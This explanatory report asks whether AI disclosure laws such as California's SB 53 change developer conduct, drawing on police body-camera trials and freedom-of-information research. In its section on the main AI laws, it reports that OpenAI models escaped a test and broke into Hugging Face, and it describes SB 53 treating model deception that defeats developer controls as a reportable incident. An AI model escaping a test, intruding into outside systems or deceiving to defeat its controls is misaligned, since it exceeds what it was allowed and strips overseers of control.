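# Does mandated visibility change the behavior of AI developers and deployers?

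## What mandated visibility is and how it is meant to change conduct

Mandated visibility is a legal duty to record, publish, hand over or report information about one's own conduct or products. Governments have long placed such duties on police officers, public officials, restaurants and factories. In the 2020s they began placing them on companies that train AI models (developers) and organizations that use AI systems on other people (deployers), such as an employer that screens job applicants with software. Depending on the law, these organizations must disclose safety plans, test results, summaries of training data, audits or accident reports. It is an open question whether the duties change what developers and deployers do or only what they write down.

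Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, because a California law, SB 53, would require such a document from January 1. It was the first major AI company to set out such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework describes how the company assesses and limits the risk that its models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, or escape human control. In its announcement, Anthropic said much of the framework came from practices it had followed for years under a voluntary 2023 policy, which it kept as a separate document.

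The law therefore largely required Anthropic to describe what it already did. The company argues that the law keeps developers from quietly dropping such practices once models grow more capable or competition gets harder. That may well be right, but the framework alone cannot show what would have happened without the law. Anthropic's practices could be the same before and after January 1 either because the law had no effect or because it kept the company from dropping them.

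### Four forms of visibility

The most basic form of visibility is being recorded. A police officer wears a camera, or a company keeps logs, and the record may go unexamined for years. SB 53 includes a small duty of this kind. A developer that redacts part of a published document must keep the full version for five years. Any change in behavior at this stage is an observer effect that comes from people knowing the record exists.

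Freedom-of-information laws impose a different duty, to hand over records on request. Someone has to make the request, and has to know or guess what to ask for. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation ready in case the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, requests it.

Publishing makes information available to everyone at once, in words the company chooses. Published documents include safety frameworks and system cards. A system card is a developer's report on one model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

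A private report to a regulator can include details that no company would publish, such as an unrepaired security hole, but only a few officials will see it. Incident reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public-records law, so a journalist cannot get them through a records request. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that the governor requested and that shaped SB 53, argues that policy should often favor publication because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot harm from a technology. It adds that some material may be better suited to an agency or a certified auditor.

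### From record to conduct

Every form of mandated visibility relies on the same theory. If an organization expects its conduct to be recorded, disclosed and read by others, and knows that someone with power can act on the record, it will behave differently in the first place.

A developer's framework might promise to test every new model, before release, for whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Making that testing visible depends first on staff recording which tests they ran and which they skipped. If a team cuts the work short to meet a deadline and records only that testing took place, no later step can recover the missing details. The next step is disclosure, for which SB 53 asks for summaries of risk assessments, and a developer can choose flattering results for a summary. Someone then has to read the document and know enough to notice that a test is missing. Governments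 are still hiring these readers. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) dates New York's first such hire to September 2026, a little over three months before the state's law takes effect.

The reader must also be able to act, or to reach someone who can. Customers can leave and investors can sell, but only the attorney general can bring a case for penalties under SB 53. Finally, the company's managers must believe that exposure is likely enough, and damaging enough, to outweigh the weeks saved on testing. If they don't, even a complete record and an alert reader won't change the company's conduct until after the harm has occurred.

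Visibility might also improve conduct directly, if people behave better merely because they are being recorded. In that case the middle of the chain would hardly matter. Trials of police body cameras have looked for this effect, with mixed results. The expectation of exposure can also push an organization to change the record without changing its conduct. A developer can publish only the flattering parts (selective disclosure) or improve a test score without making the model safer (gaming). Its staff can stop writing candid memos, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Any of these may make the mandate look successful to an outsider.

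Mandated visibility can also change conduct more slowly, by informing later legislation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after SB 53 passed, presents the law as a way to avoid choosing between acting early, which may lock in bad rules, and waiting, which may leave the public exposed. The state first makes companies produce evidence. On that view, SB 53 could be worth having even if no developer behaved differently in 2026, because conduct would change later if lawmakers used what they had learned.

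### Transparency and accountability

Transparency means that outsiders can see what a company does, while accountability means that someone can demand an explanation for its conduct and impose a consequence. One can easily exist with little of the other. A company could publish an honest account of the tests it skipped even if nobody were entitled to object. A regulator that receives confidential reports and can issue fines can hold a company accountable with very little public transparency.

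Bommasani and colleagues treat transparency as a means to accountability, necessary but often insufficient without some way to verify what companies disclose. They also respond to the criticism that disclosure campaigns are "transparency washing", meaning that they go on without achieving more substantive change. They answer that publishing disclosures lets governments, reporters and researchers pressure companies together, and that a concrete plan for analyzing the disclosures helps turn them into progress. By that reasoning, the criticism still applies to a disclosure duty if nobody reads the disclosures and there is no plan to analyze them.

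SB 53 goes beyond disclosure. The law firm Davis Polk notes that large developers must carry out what their published frameworks describe, and that a developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But developers write their own frameworks, so a developer can limit its exposure to penalties by committing to less. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the statute prescribes no particular methods, and that a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days.

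Verification is the other weak point. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers are more useful than that list suggests, because they see what no published document contains, but the system still depends on someone coming forward. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

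### What the main AI laws require

The American laws on the most capable models closely resemble one another. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois acts as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine state, European and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. It found that all nine include a published safety framework but differ on which models and harms to cover. Two of the laws discussed below address other subjects, with AB 2013 covering training data and New York City's Local Law 144 covering hiring.

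| Law | Who must disclose | What they must disclose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 (2021) | Employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotion in the city | A summary of a yearly independent bias audit, which compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races; notice to candidates | City enforcement since July 5, 2023 |
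| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (2024) | Developers that offer such models in the EU, with extra duties for models posing "systemic risk" | A public summary of training data; technical documentation; for systemic-risk models, also risk assessments and serious incidents | Duties since August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
| California AB 2013 (2024) | Developers of generative AI available to Californians and released since January 1, 2022 | Documentation of the training data, on the developer's website | In force since January 1, 2026 |
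| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework, a report on each new model, critical safety incidents, risks from internal use | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Much the same as SB 53, plus registration with ownership details | Registration open; in force from January 1, 2027 |
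| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Large frontier developers | A safety framework and incident reports; outside audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

How much a law makes visible depends largely on its definitions. The statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, addresses "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come about in one of a few ways, including expert help with weapons of mass destruction and a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law defines such incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work,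 counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if the model uses it to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after OpenAI's own models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

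The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops this direct rule about conduct but keeps the duties of visibility. It replaces the original article with one close to California's and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a shorter incident-reporting deadline than California's, giving developers 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety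 Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois went furthest on verification. CSIS lists outside evaluation as a hard obligation in the state's SB 315, whereas SB 53 and RAISE only require developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

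The European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Signatories with systemic-risk models send a safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, and publish summaries where that helps to assess or limit the risk. The main reader is thus a regulator, whereas the American states require developers to publish the framework itself online. A December 2025 executive order set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

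### Why a count of reports can mislead

Suppose one of these laws works. The natural thing to look at would be the number of reported incidents, and that number is treacherous, because a visibility law can alter both what happens and how much of it comes to light:

reported misconduct = actual misconduct × the chance that it gets reported

Suppose 100 incidents occur in the year before a law and 40% are reported to the authorities, giving 40 reports. The next year, companies take more care and only 80 incidents occur, but the law raises the reporting rate to 60%, giving 48 reports. The official count has risen by a fifth even though the number of incidents has fallen by a fifth.

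A worse year can also look better. If staff become wary of writing things down and report only 30% of 120 incidents, the count falls from 40 to 36. The count depends on both the number of incidents and the reporting rate, so it cannot establish either one alone. In the first example, the count would have stayed at 40 if the reporting rate had risen to 50%, and any higher rate would have made an improvement look like a worse year. Researchers therefore need a second source of information. They can use an outcome that does not depend on the reporting channel, such as an independent test of the product, or inspect a random sample of firms and see what share of the incidents they find had been reported.

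From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must issue yearly anonymized and aggregated summaries of critical safety incidents, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York will follow in 2028. California's summaries will not name companies, and nobody kept an equivalent count before the law. If the first summary shows very few incidents, the models could be safe, but it could just as easily be that the definition excludes most of what goes wrong, or that developers failed to notice or report it.

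### How researchers isolate the effect of a rule

Even a perfect count would not show whether a new law changed conduct, since conduct changes for many other reasons. A randomized trial can identify the cause. If chance alone decides which officers wear a camera, the two groups will be alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure, so the cameras caused any later difference larger than chance would explain. Random assignment does not solve the reporting problem, however. If cameras make citizens more willing to complain, complaints will rise in the camera group whatever the officers do, so a good trial also needs an outcome that researchers measure in the same way for both groups.

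When researchers can't randomly assign which firms a rule covers, they often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group under the rule with the change in a similar group outside it. Suppose incidents at covered firms fall from 50 a year to 40, while at comparable firms elsewhere they fall from 50 to 45. Covered firms would apparently have had 5 fewer incidents even without the rule, so the rule's estimated effect is a reduction of 5 incidents a year. This estimate is reliable only if incidents in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

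AI laws mostly offer neither random assignment nor a clear comparison group. SB 53 bound every developer above its thresholds on the same day. There are few such developers; in October 2025 Singer and Phillips-Robins cited outside estimates that only a handful of models exceeded the computing threshold. Randomly assigning the requirements among so few companies would prove little, because one company's bad year could outweigh any effect of the law. There is also no obvious comparison group. A developer sells the same model in California and in Texas, and firms below the threshold are smaller and build weaker systems, so their records may not follow the same trend. Some companies, including Anthropic, had also adopted the required practices before they had to. And the harms that matter most to these laws may be too rare to show a trend.

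Local Law 144 is a partial exception because it covers many employers and applies in only one city, but a comparison would still need hiring data that employers seldom release. Bommasani and colleagues accept the general difficulty. They observe that medicine can give priority to randomized trials, but the science of evaluating AI is too immature for that, so they also draw on simulations and the history of other industries. Policing is one field with experiments to borrow from, because departments have assigned body cameras at random.

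## What the body-camera trials found about being recorded

A body camera is a video and audio recorder worn by a police officer. American departments bought them in large numbers after several widely publicized deaths at the hands of police, including that of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. By 2016, 60% of local departments had fully deployed them, according to *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020), a review that pools the results of 30 studies. Many departments were still handing out cameras when researchers arrived, so the cameras could be assigned at random, and the trials could test directly whether being recorded changes behavior.

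### Why a camera should restrain both sides

The theory behind body cameras is that knowing they are being watched makes people self-aware, so they tend to follow social norms more closely, and that fear of being caught and punished makes them break fewer rules. *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) argued that a camera should affect both the officer and the suspect. It gives the officer a reason to avoid unnecessary force and the suspect a reason to calm down, which also makes force less likely because resistance commonly triggers it.

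Older kinds of camera gave this theory only partial support. The same paper cites a pooled analysis of 44 studies in which public surveillance cameras reduced crime by 16%. Most of that reduction came from car parks, where crime fell by 51%, and the cameras had little effect on violence. Speed cameras reduced the share of vehicles that were speeding by up to 65%. Ariel and colleagues expected body cameras to work better than surveillance cameras because they are in plain view and make detection almost certain. But they also observed that violent crime tends to involve little deliberation, and the same is true of much police force. Someone in a struggle may not think about the camera. Civilians may not even notice it. Lum and colleagues cite three studies in which most people could not remember whether the officers they had met were wearing one.

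### From Rialto to Santa Catarina

The first randomized trial began in February 2012 in Rialto, California, a city of about 100,000 people. The department had 54 frontline officers, too few to split into two groups, so Ariel and colleagues randomized 12-hour shifts. Over a year, they assigned 489 shifts to use cameras and 499 to go without, and the same officers worked both kinds. The researchers counted reported uses of batons, pepper spray, Tasers and any other force beyond basic holds.

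Officers used force 8 times in camera shifts and 17 times in control shifts. The rate was about twice as high without cameras, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 0.91 to 4.78 times, which includes the possibility of no effect. A second calculation, based on average rates, narrowly excluded that possibility. With only 25 incidents, a few more or fewer could have changed either finding.

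The differences were more striking between the trial year and the year before. Complaints fell from 24 to 3, and uses of force from 67 to 25. But the years were not randomly assigned, and complaints barely differed between the two kinds of shift, with two from camera shifts and one from a control shift. Force also fell in shifts without cameras. Those shifts, half of all shifts that year, had 17 incidents, equivalent to 34 in a full year, or about half the earlier 67. The researchers suggest that officers learned restraint on camera and carried it into their other shifts. Anything else that changed in the department that year could have produced the same pattern.

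Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers*, repeated the design in ten trials with eight police forces, covering 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts. Officers used force 785 times in camera shifts and 761 times in control shifts, and the pooled effect was indistinguishable from zero. Force fell at some sites and rose at others. Assaults on officers were 15% more frequent with cameras, at 25 per 1,000 arrests compared with 22 in control shifts. This increase was no longer statistically significant when the two smallest sites, which had 22 and 23 officers, were excluded. One of these sites recorded one assault in camera shifts and none in control shifts, and the other recorded six and one.

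*The Benefits of Body-Worn Cameras* (Braga, Coldren and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of more than 400 officers in four Las Vegas police districts, with cameras randomly assigned to officers rather than shifts. Officers with cameras drew fewer complaints and filed fewer force reports than those without. Both groups had volunteered before the random assignment, so the comparison between them is fair, but officers who volunteer to wear a camera may respond to it differently from officers who have no choice.

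In the largest of these trials, *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2017) randomly gave cameras to 1,189 officers in Washington, DC, and none to 1,035. They published their analysis plan before seeing the data and measured outcomes over the first seven months after cameras arrived in each district. Officers without cameras reported 807 use-of-force incidents and drew 280 complaints per 1,000 officers a year. Officers with cameras reported about 74 more incidents and drew 57 more complaints per 1,000, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

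A null result is informative only if the trial could have detected a real effect. In Washington, the confidence interval for the effect on police use of force ran from about 95 fewer incidents per 1,000 officers to 250 more. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 12%, let alone the halving in Rialto. The journal version of the Washington study, *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019), also reports very small and statistically insignificant effects.

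A trial in Santa Catarina, Brazil, had very different results. In *De-escalation technology*, Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues (2022) randomly chose 150 officers to wear cameras and 295 to go without for fourteen weeks in late 2018. On two random days each week, nobody wore one. The researchers compared police dispatches to incidents where at least one officer present had a camera with those where none did. Dispatches with a camera were 61% less likely to involve force. Relations between police and citizens improved only at incidents police had classed as low risk beforehand, where there was still time to keep things calm, and only when a junior officer wore the camera. The researchers suspect that junior officers had careers to protect, and that their cameras also recorded their superiors.

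Officers were also 20% more likely to record a victim in their reports and 69% more likely to record domestic violence. Barbosa and colleagues interpret this as more accurate reporting, which is plausible because an officer takes a risk by leaving out something a camera has captured. But they had no access to the footage, so they could not check the reports against it.

In Brazil, officers who usually wore cameras showed no reduction in force on days without them, but they still wrote fuller reports. This counts against the idea from the Rialto trial that officers learn restraint and keep it when the camera is gone.

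### What the studies show together

Lum and colleagues pooled the studies completed up to September 2019 and estimated that cameras reduced complaints by 16.6%, with a confidence interval from 0.7% to 30%. They estimated that use of force fell by 6.8%, but the interval ran from a 19.5% fall to a 7.9% rise. They found no sign that officers with cameras stopped initiating activity and only answered calls, as some police leaders had feared. Officers with cameras initiated about 4% more activity, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

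The fall in complaints is the best supported of these results and also the hardest to interpret. Officers may have treated people better, or people may have behaved better. Encounters may also have been just as bad but led to fewer complaints, for instance because police showed potential complainants a video that made the complainants' own conduct look poor. As with incident reports, the count alone cannot distinguish better conduct from less reporting.

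Force counts have the opposite bias, because officers report their own use of force. An officer who knows that a camera recorded a takedown is more likely to report it, so cameras could reduce force while leaving the official count unchanged. Yokum and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but considered it implausible that unreported force would fall sharply while reported force barely changed.

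Other evidence is also mixed. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*, part of a US Justice Department database that rates programs, lists an Australian randomized trial as having negative effects on both force and complaints, the opposite of what cameras are meant to achieve. In *Body-worn cameras, police arrests, and bureaucratic discretion*, Headley, Baker and Kang used difference-in-differences to study 697 American police agencies from 2008 to 2019. After departments adopted cameras, arrests of Black people fell by about 5.5%, while arrests of white people did not change significantly. The fall was concentrated in alcohol-related cases, where officers have considerable discretion, and did not extend to violent or property crime. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because departments chose when to adopt cameras. But it fits the Brazilian result, where cameras also mattered most when officers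 had time and freedom to choose what to do.

### Why the results conflict

One possible reason is that the control groups were not fully free of cameras. In Washington, at least one officer from the camera group attended about 70% of the calls the researchers could check, so much of the control group's work took place near a camera. Randomizing shifts avoids this mixing, but the same officers then work both with and without cameras and may carry habits from one condition to the other. Either problem would make the control group behave partly as if it were on film, and the trial would underestimate the effect.

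Barbosa and colleagues measured the size of this problem by reanalyzing their own data at the officer level, as in the Washington trial. The fall in force shrank from 61% to 26.5%. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) named the idea in *Contagious Accountability*, which covers complaints in the multi-site trials. Complaints did not detectably differ between the two groups but fell compared with the period before the trials.

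Spillover probably explains part of the disagreement, but it cannot explain all of it. Lum and colleagues judged that 24 of their 30 studies probably suffered from it. If spillover were hiding a large effect, the cleaner studies should show bigger reductions in force. Their average reduction was 7.3%, compared with 6.8% in the others, though this is a weak test because only four of the cleaner studies measured force. Trials that randomized officers and trials that randomized shifts also had almost identical averages.

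Washington may have had less misconduct left to prevent. The Justice Department had found a pattern of excessive force there in the late 1990s, and the city carried out reforms under federal oversight from 2001 to 2008. Before its trial, Rialto recorded about 1.2 uses of force a year per frontline officer. Washington's control group reported 0.8, although the two departments count force differently. In Santa Catarina, the improvement in encounters was nearly five times larger in areas with more past force. But that comparison is in absolute terms, and areas with more force have more of it to reduce.

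Lum and colleagues tested this explanation across departments. Five agencies, including those in Las Vegas and Spokane, Washington, had recently gone through an official review or a major incident. Complaints fell by an average of 38% in these five and 10% in the others. The gap was suggestive but not statistically significant, and the difference for use of force was even smaller. A low starting rate is still a reasonable explanation for the result in Washington, D.C., but the evidence for it is modest.

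Another possible explanation is that bystanders' phones and security cameras had already produced whatever effect cameras can have. Yokum and colleagues checked this by looking at police use of force at night, when fewer of those cameras can see what happens, and still found no effect from body cameras. They had not planned this check in advance, and darkness changes much else about police work, but the result doesn't support this explanation.

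The explanation with the most dramatic numbers is about who decides when the camera records. The protocol for the ten multi-site trials told officers to record every encounter, but several departments let officers choose when to record. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, grouped the sites by how officers had actually used their cameras. The percentages below compare rates of force relative to arrests, so they may not match the raw counts.

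| How officers used the cameras | Sites | Uses of force, camera shifts | Uses of force, control shifts | Difference in the rate with cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the protocol | 3 | 76 | 140 | 37% lower |
| Used discretion in camera shifts only | 3 | 123 | 72 | 71% higher |
| Broke the protocol in both kinds of shift | 4 | 586 | 549 | No detectable effect |

The comparison between groups of sites does not establish that cameras work if officers cannot turn them off, because nobody assigned discretion at random. The researchers had planned to examine subgroups, but they could sort the sites only after seeing how each department had behaved. A department that keeps its officers to a research protocol may well supervise them better in other ways. Two of the three sites that followed the protocol were also very small, with 22 and 23 officers.

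Officers may have switched cameras on when trouble was already starting, but that alone would not explain the 71% increase in incidents on camera shifts, because those shifts were chosen at random. The authors speculate that turning on a camera in a tense moment makes a suspect more aggressive. Officers may also have been more likely to report force that was caught on film.

Lum and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked at discretion: force was 16% lower on average where officers had little choice over recording and 22% higher where they had a lot. The trend was statistically significant, though neither figure was on its own. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the review includes the same ten trials. In Washington, force did not fall even though the rules required recording and officers in the camera group each uploaded about 665 videos a year, compared with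 14 in the control group. Removing officers' choice over recording may be necessary for an effect, but it was not enough in Washington.

The remaining explanation is that the effect of cameras may depend on whether anyone watches the footage. A video that no supervisor opens creates little risk of punishment unless someone complains. With one exception, the 30 studies in the review compared officers who wore cameras with officers who did not, so they do not isolate the effect of watching the footage. Lum and colleagues tested eight possible reasons for the conflicting results, but not footage review. They also say that research has not directly addressed whether cameras strengthen police accountability. In Rialto, officers routinely watched their own recordings, which may have helped, but the trial did not separate the effect of coaching from the effect of filming.

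If nobody reviews the record, recording can change behavior only through the observer effect, in which people act differently because they know they are being watched. The most famous evidence for this effect is shaky. In the 1920s, researchers at the Hawthorne Works, a factory near Chicago, varied the lighting to see how it affected output. According to the popular account, production rose with every change, even when the light got dimmer, because the workers knew they were being studied. The economists Steven Levitt and John List later recovered the original data and, in a 2011 reanalysis, found no such pattern, though they did find hints of subtler effects. Yokum and colleagues cite experiments in which signs of being watched, such as pictures of eyes, increased honesty and charitable giving, but they also cite two reviews that found no Hawthorne effect, one of which compared patients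 in medical trials with similar patients outside them. Being watched can change behavior in some settings, but not reliably enough for legislators to count on it.

### What carries over to AI companies

The most important difference is that a camera records conduct as it happens, while a safety framework or system card is a later account by the company it describes. An officer at most decides when the camera runs, so the developer has far more discretion than any officer in the trials had. If control over when a camera runs can undermine its effect, as the multi-site results suggest, control over the whole account is a more serious problem.

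The camera trials may also understate how much visibility can affect a company. Police officers often decide to use force within seconds, whereas deciding to release a model can take weeks and involve managers and lawyers who know that a report is due. Surveillance cameras worked better against car-park crime than against violence, and Brazilian body cameras worked where a situation had not yet escalated. Both results suggest that being recorded influences people more when they have time to think about their actions. If so, the null result in Washington is weak evidence that disclosure laws won't influence developers.

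Body cameras were meant to calm civilians as well as officers. That benefit has no counterpart in AI, because a published framework does not calm anyone who might otherwise provoke the developer. The trials also studied individuals who knew that a device was recording them personally, whereas in a company, different people may skip a test, approve the release and write the report. Randomized evidence is scarce even for individual workers outside policing. *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors*, a plan for a new trial, notes that camera studies of prison staff and ambulance crews have typically not been randomized.

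The closest equivalent to a body camera in an AI company would be an automatic test log that staff could not edit or switch off. Unlike inspections at known times, it would cover ordinary working days. Such a log could be useful even if regulators rarely opened it. In the Santa Catarina trial, officers wrote fuller reports when a second record existed, and a developer might likewise write a fuller system card if the regulator could ask for the log behind it. Nobody has tested this with companies. A regulator could start by comparing a sample of published test results with the logs, which would also show how much developers had been leaving out.

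## How freedom-of-information laws change officials and their records

Freedom-of-information laws give outsiders a right to see records that officials already keep, whereas body cameras create new records. The US Congress passed its Freedom of Information Act in 1966, and the states adopted laws modeled on it. By January 2022, 129 countries with more than 80% of the world's population had such laws, according to Selin and Butcher's *How Free Is Information?* Britain's act came into force in 2005 and covers more than 100,000 public bodies, including schools and doctors' practices, according to Worthy's *Freedom of Information* (2025).

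In one respect, freedom-of-information laws resemble AI disclosure more closely than cameras do, because officials, like developers, choose what to write down knowing that outsiders may read it. Researchers can therefore ask whether officials behave better under these laws and whether they keep worse records.

### From request to appeal

To make a freedom-of-information request, a person writes to an agency and describes the records they want. The agency searches its files and replies, usually by a legal deadline. It may withhold exempt material, such as records from a police investigation or confidential policy advice. A requester who is refused can appeal to a more senior official, an information commissioner or a court, depending on the jurisdiction.

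The terms of freedom-of-information laws vary a good deal, even within the United States. *Electoral Incentives and Government Transparency* (Fisman, Malatinszky and Yegen, 2025) reports that in 2024, eight states required a response to most requests within three days and twelve set no deadline. It also cites a comparison in which the average fee was $2 in Washington State and $431 in Idaho.

Selin and Butcher call this "passive" transparency, because the public must ask and the agency may refuse. They give the example of New York, which in 2020 repealed a law that had kept police disciplinary files secret. Many requests followed, and departments responded differently under the same statute. Many declined to hand over the files, some quoted labor costs of tens of thousands of dollars, and others said they had no disciplinary records.

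A freedom-of-information law may have no effect unless people can appeal against a refusal. Fisman and colleagues cite a 2023 study of aid agencies by Honig and co-authors. After the agencies adopted access-to-information policies, their development projects had better results, but only where people could appeal.

### Corruption after stronger laws

*Sunshine as disinfectant* (Cordis and Warren, 2014) provides the most encouraging American evidence. It tracks corruption convictions of state and local officials in states that replaced a weak freedom-of-information law with a strong one. Conviction rates roughly doubled after the switch, then gradually declined. Cordis and Warren infer that the stronger laws first made corruption easier to detect, and that officials then responded to the greater risk of being caught by committing about 20% fewer corrupt acts.

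A made-up example shows how much the conclusion depends on that inference. Suppose officials commit 1,000 corrupt acts a year and 5% lead to a conviction, giving 50 convictions. A new law doubles the chance of conviction to 10%, and convictions rise to 100. If officials then commit a fifth fewer corrupt acts, convictions fall to 80, still well above the original 50 even though corruption has declined. But 1,000 corrupt acts and an 8% chance of conviction would also produce 80 convictions. The chance might fall from 10% to 8% if officials got better at hiding what they did, or if prosecutors finished with a backlog of old cases. Conviction data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, which is the same reporting-rate problem as before.

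Cordis and Warren do have further evidence that the laws were responsible. Federal officials are not subject to state records laws, and their conviction rates showed no matching change, so a general crackdown on corruption is an unlikely explanation. The changes were also larger in states that had more intense media coverage, altered their laws more, or imposed strong liabilities on officials who broke them.

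Another objection is that convictions from an earlier scandal may look like a result of the law. Governments often adopt freedom-of-information laws after a scandal or when corruption seems to be getting worse, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is Sunlight Really a Good Disinfectant?* (2016), a review of the research by a supporter of such laws. Convictions can take years, so those from the original scandal may come after the law passes. The comparison with federal officials only partly addresses this problem, because a scandal in a state capital may not involve any federal officials.

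Studies that compare countries are less encouraging. *Do Freedom of Information Laws Decrease Corruption?* (Costa, 2013) used the introduction of these laws in several countries as a natural experiment and found that perceived corruption rose after adoption, while measures of the quality of governance fell. The rise in perceived corruption came mainly in the first years, appeared to occur in countries with a free press, and was not followed by a significant long-term decrease. *Transparency pays?* (Vadlamannati and Cooray) also found that perceived corruption rose after adoption, using data on 132 countries from 1990 to 2011.

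The free-press result suggests that journalists used the laws to expose existing corruption, which is more plausible than a right to request documents making officials more corrupt. If that fully explained the result, perceptions of corruption should eventually have improved as officials became more careful, but Costa found no sign of this. Perceptions may lag behind changes in behavior, or the laws may have exposed corruption without reducing it. The one favorable cross-country result that readers of the blog put forward, a 2011 study for Norway's aid agency, controlled only for countries' level of human development, so other differences between the countries could explain the improvement it found.

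### Ration cards in Delhi

A field experiment in India avoids these problems by measuring whether people received a service. In *Is transparency an effective anti‐corruption strategy?*, Peisakhin and Pinto (2010) studied applications for ration cards, which entitle poor households to free or subsidized food. Officials often expected a bribe, and the researchers tested whether a formal request under India's 2005 Right to Information Act could work in place of one.

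Yale Alumni Magazine's *Shine a light* describes a study that recruited about 100 slum dwellers in New Delhi, all eligible for a card and most earning about $1.50 a day. One group gave their applications to a middleman, with $20 each for a bribe. Another applied in the ordinary way and then filed an information request, which cost 25 cents, asking about the application's status and the average processing time. A third group submitted a letter of support from a local nonprofit, and the last group just applied and waited.

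Within a year, 94% of applicants who bribed and 94% of those who filed a request had a card, compared with 21% of the other applicants, according to *Using RTI Rivals Bribery in Fighting Bureaucracy* (2011), a summary of the experiment. The median wait was 82 days with a bribe, 120 days with a request and 343 days for people who did nothing extra. The wait was longer with a request than with a bribe partly because applicants filed their requests days or weeks after applying. Each group had only about 25 people, but the difference between 94% and 21% is far too large to put down to chance.

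Peisakhin (2012) extended the test to voter registration and included middle-class applicants. Among the poor, the median wait was 140 days with a bribe and 164 with an information request. For the middle class, it was 123 and 150. In both groups, applicants who did neither waited more than 300 days. Filing a request nearly eliminated the difference between the classes.

The requests got applications moving without exposing anything, since applicants asked only a routine question. The researchers say they cannot shed much light on why this worked, but the legal duty to answer may be part of the reason. Letters of support also drew an official's attention to a particular applicant, yet they were almost useless. Unlike a letter, an information request creates a legal duty to answer, and India's law provides for penalties against individual officials who fail to do so. This fits Cordis and Warren's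 finding that state laws had more effect when they made officials liable for breaking them.

The experiment does not show whether the service improved for everyone. Officials may have processed the requesters' applications first and made other applicants wait longer. If every applicant in Delhi filed a request, the advantage might disappear, or the office might speed up.

The conditions were also unusually favorable. Each applicant wanted one specific thing, knew which office was responsible and could tell at once whether the request had worked. Someone worried that an AI developer skipped a safety test has none of these advantages. They may not know which test to ask about, and better testing would bring them no visible benefit.

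### The chilling effect

Critics of these laws, including several former prime ministers, argue that the laws damage government because officials may write a blander memo, or none at all, if they know it may end up in a newspaper. Tony Blair, whose government passed Britain's act, later said it made people cautious about recording decisions. David Cameron complained that the act was "furring up the arteries of government".

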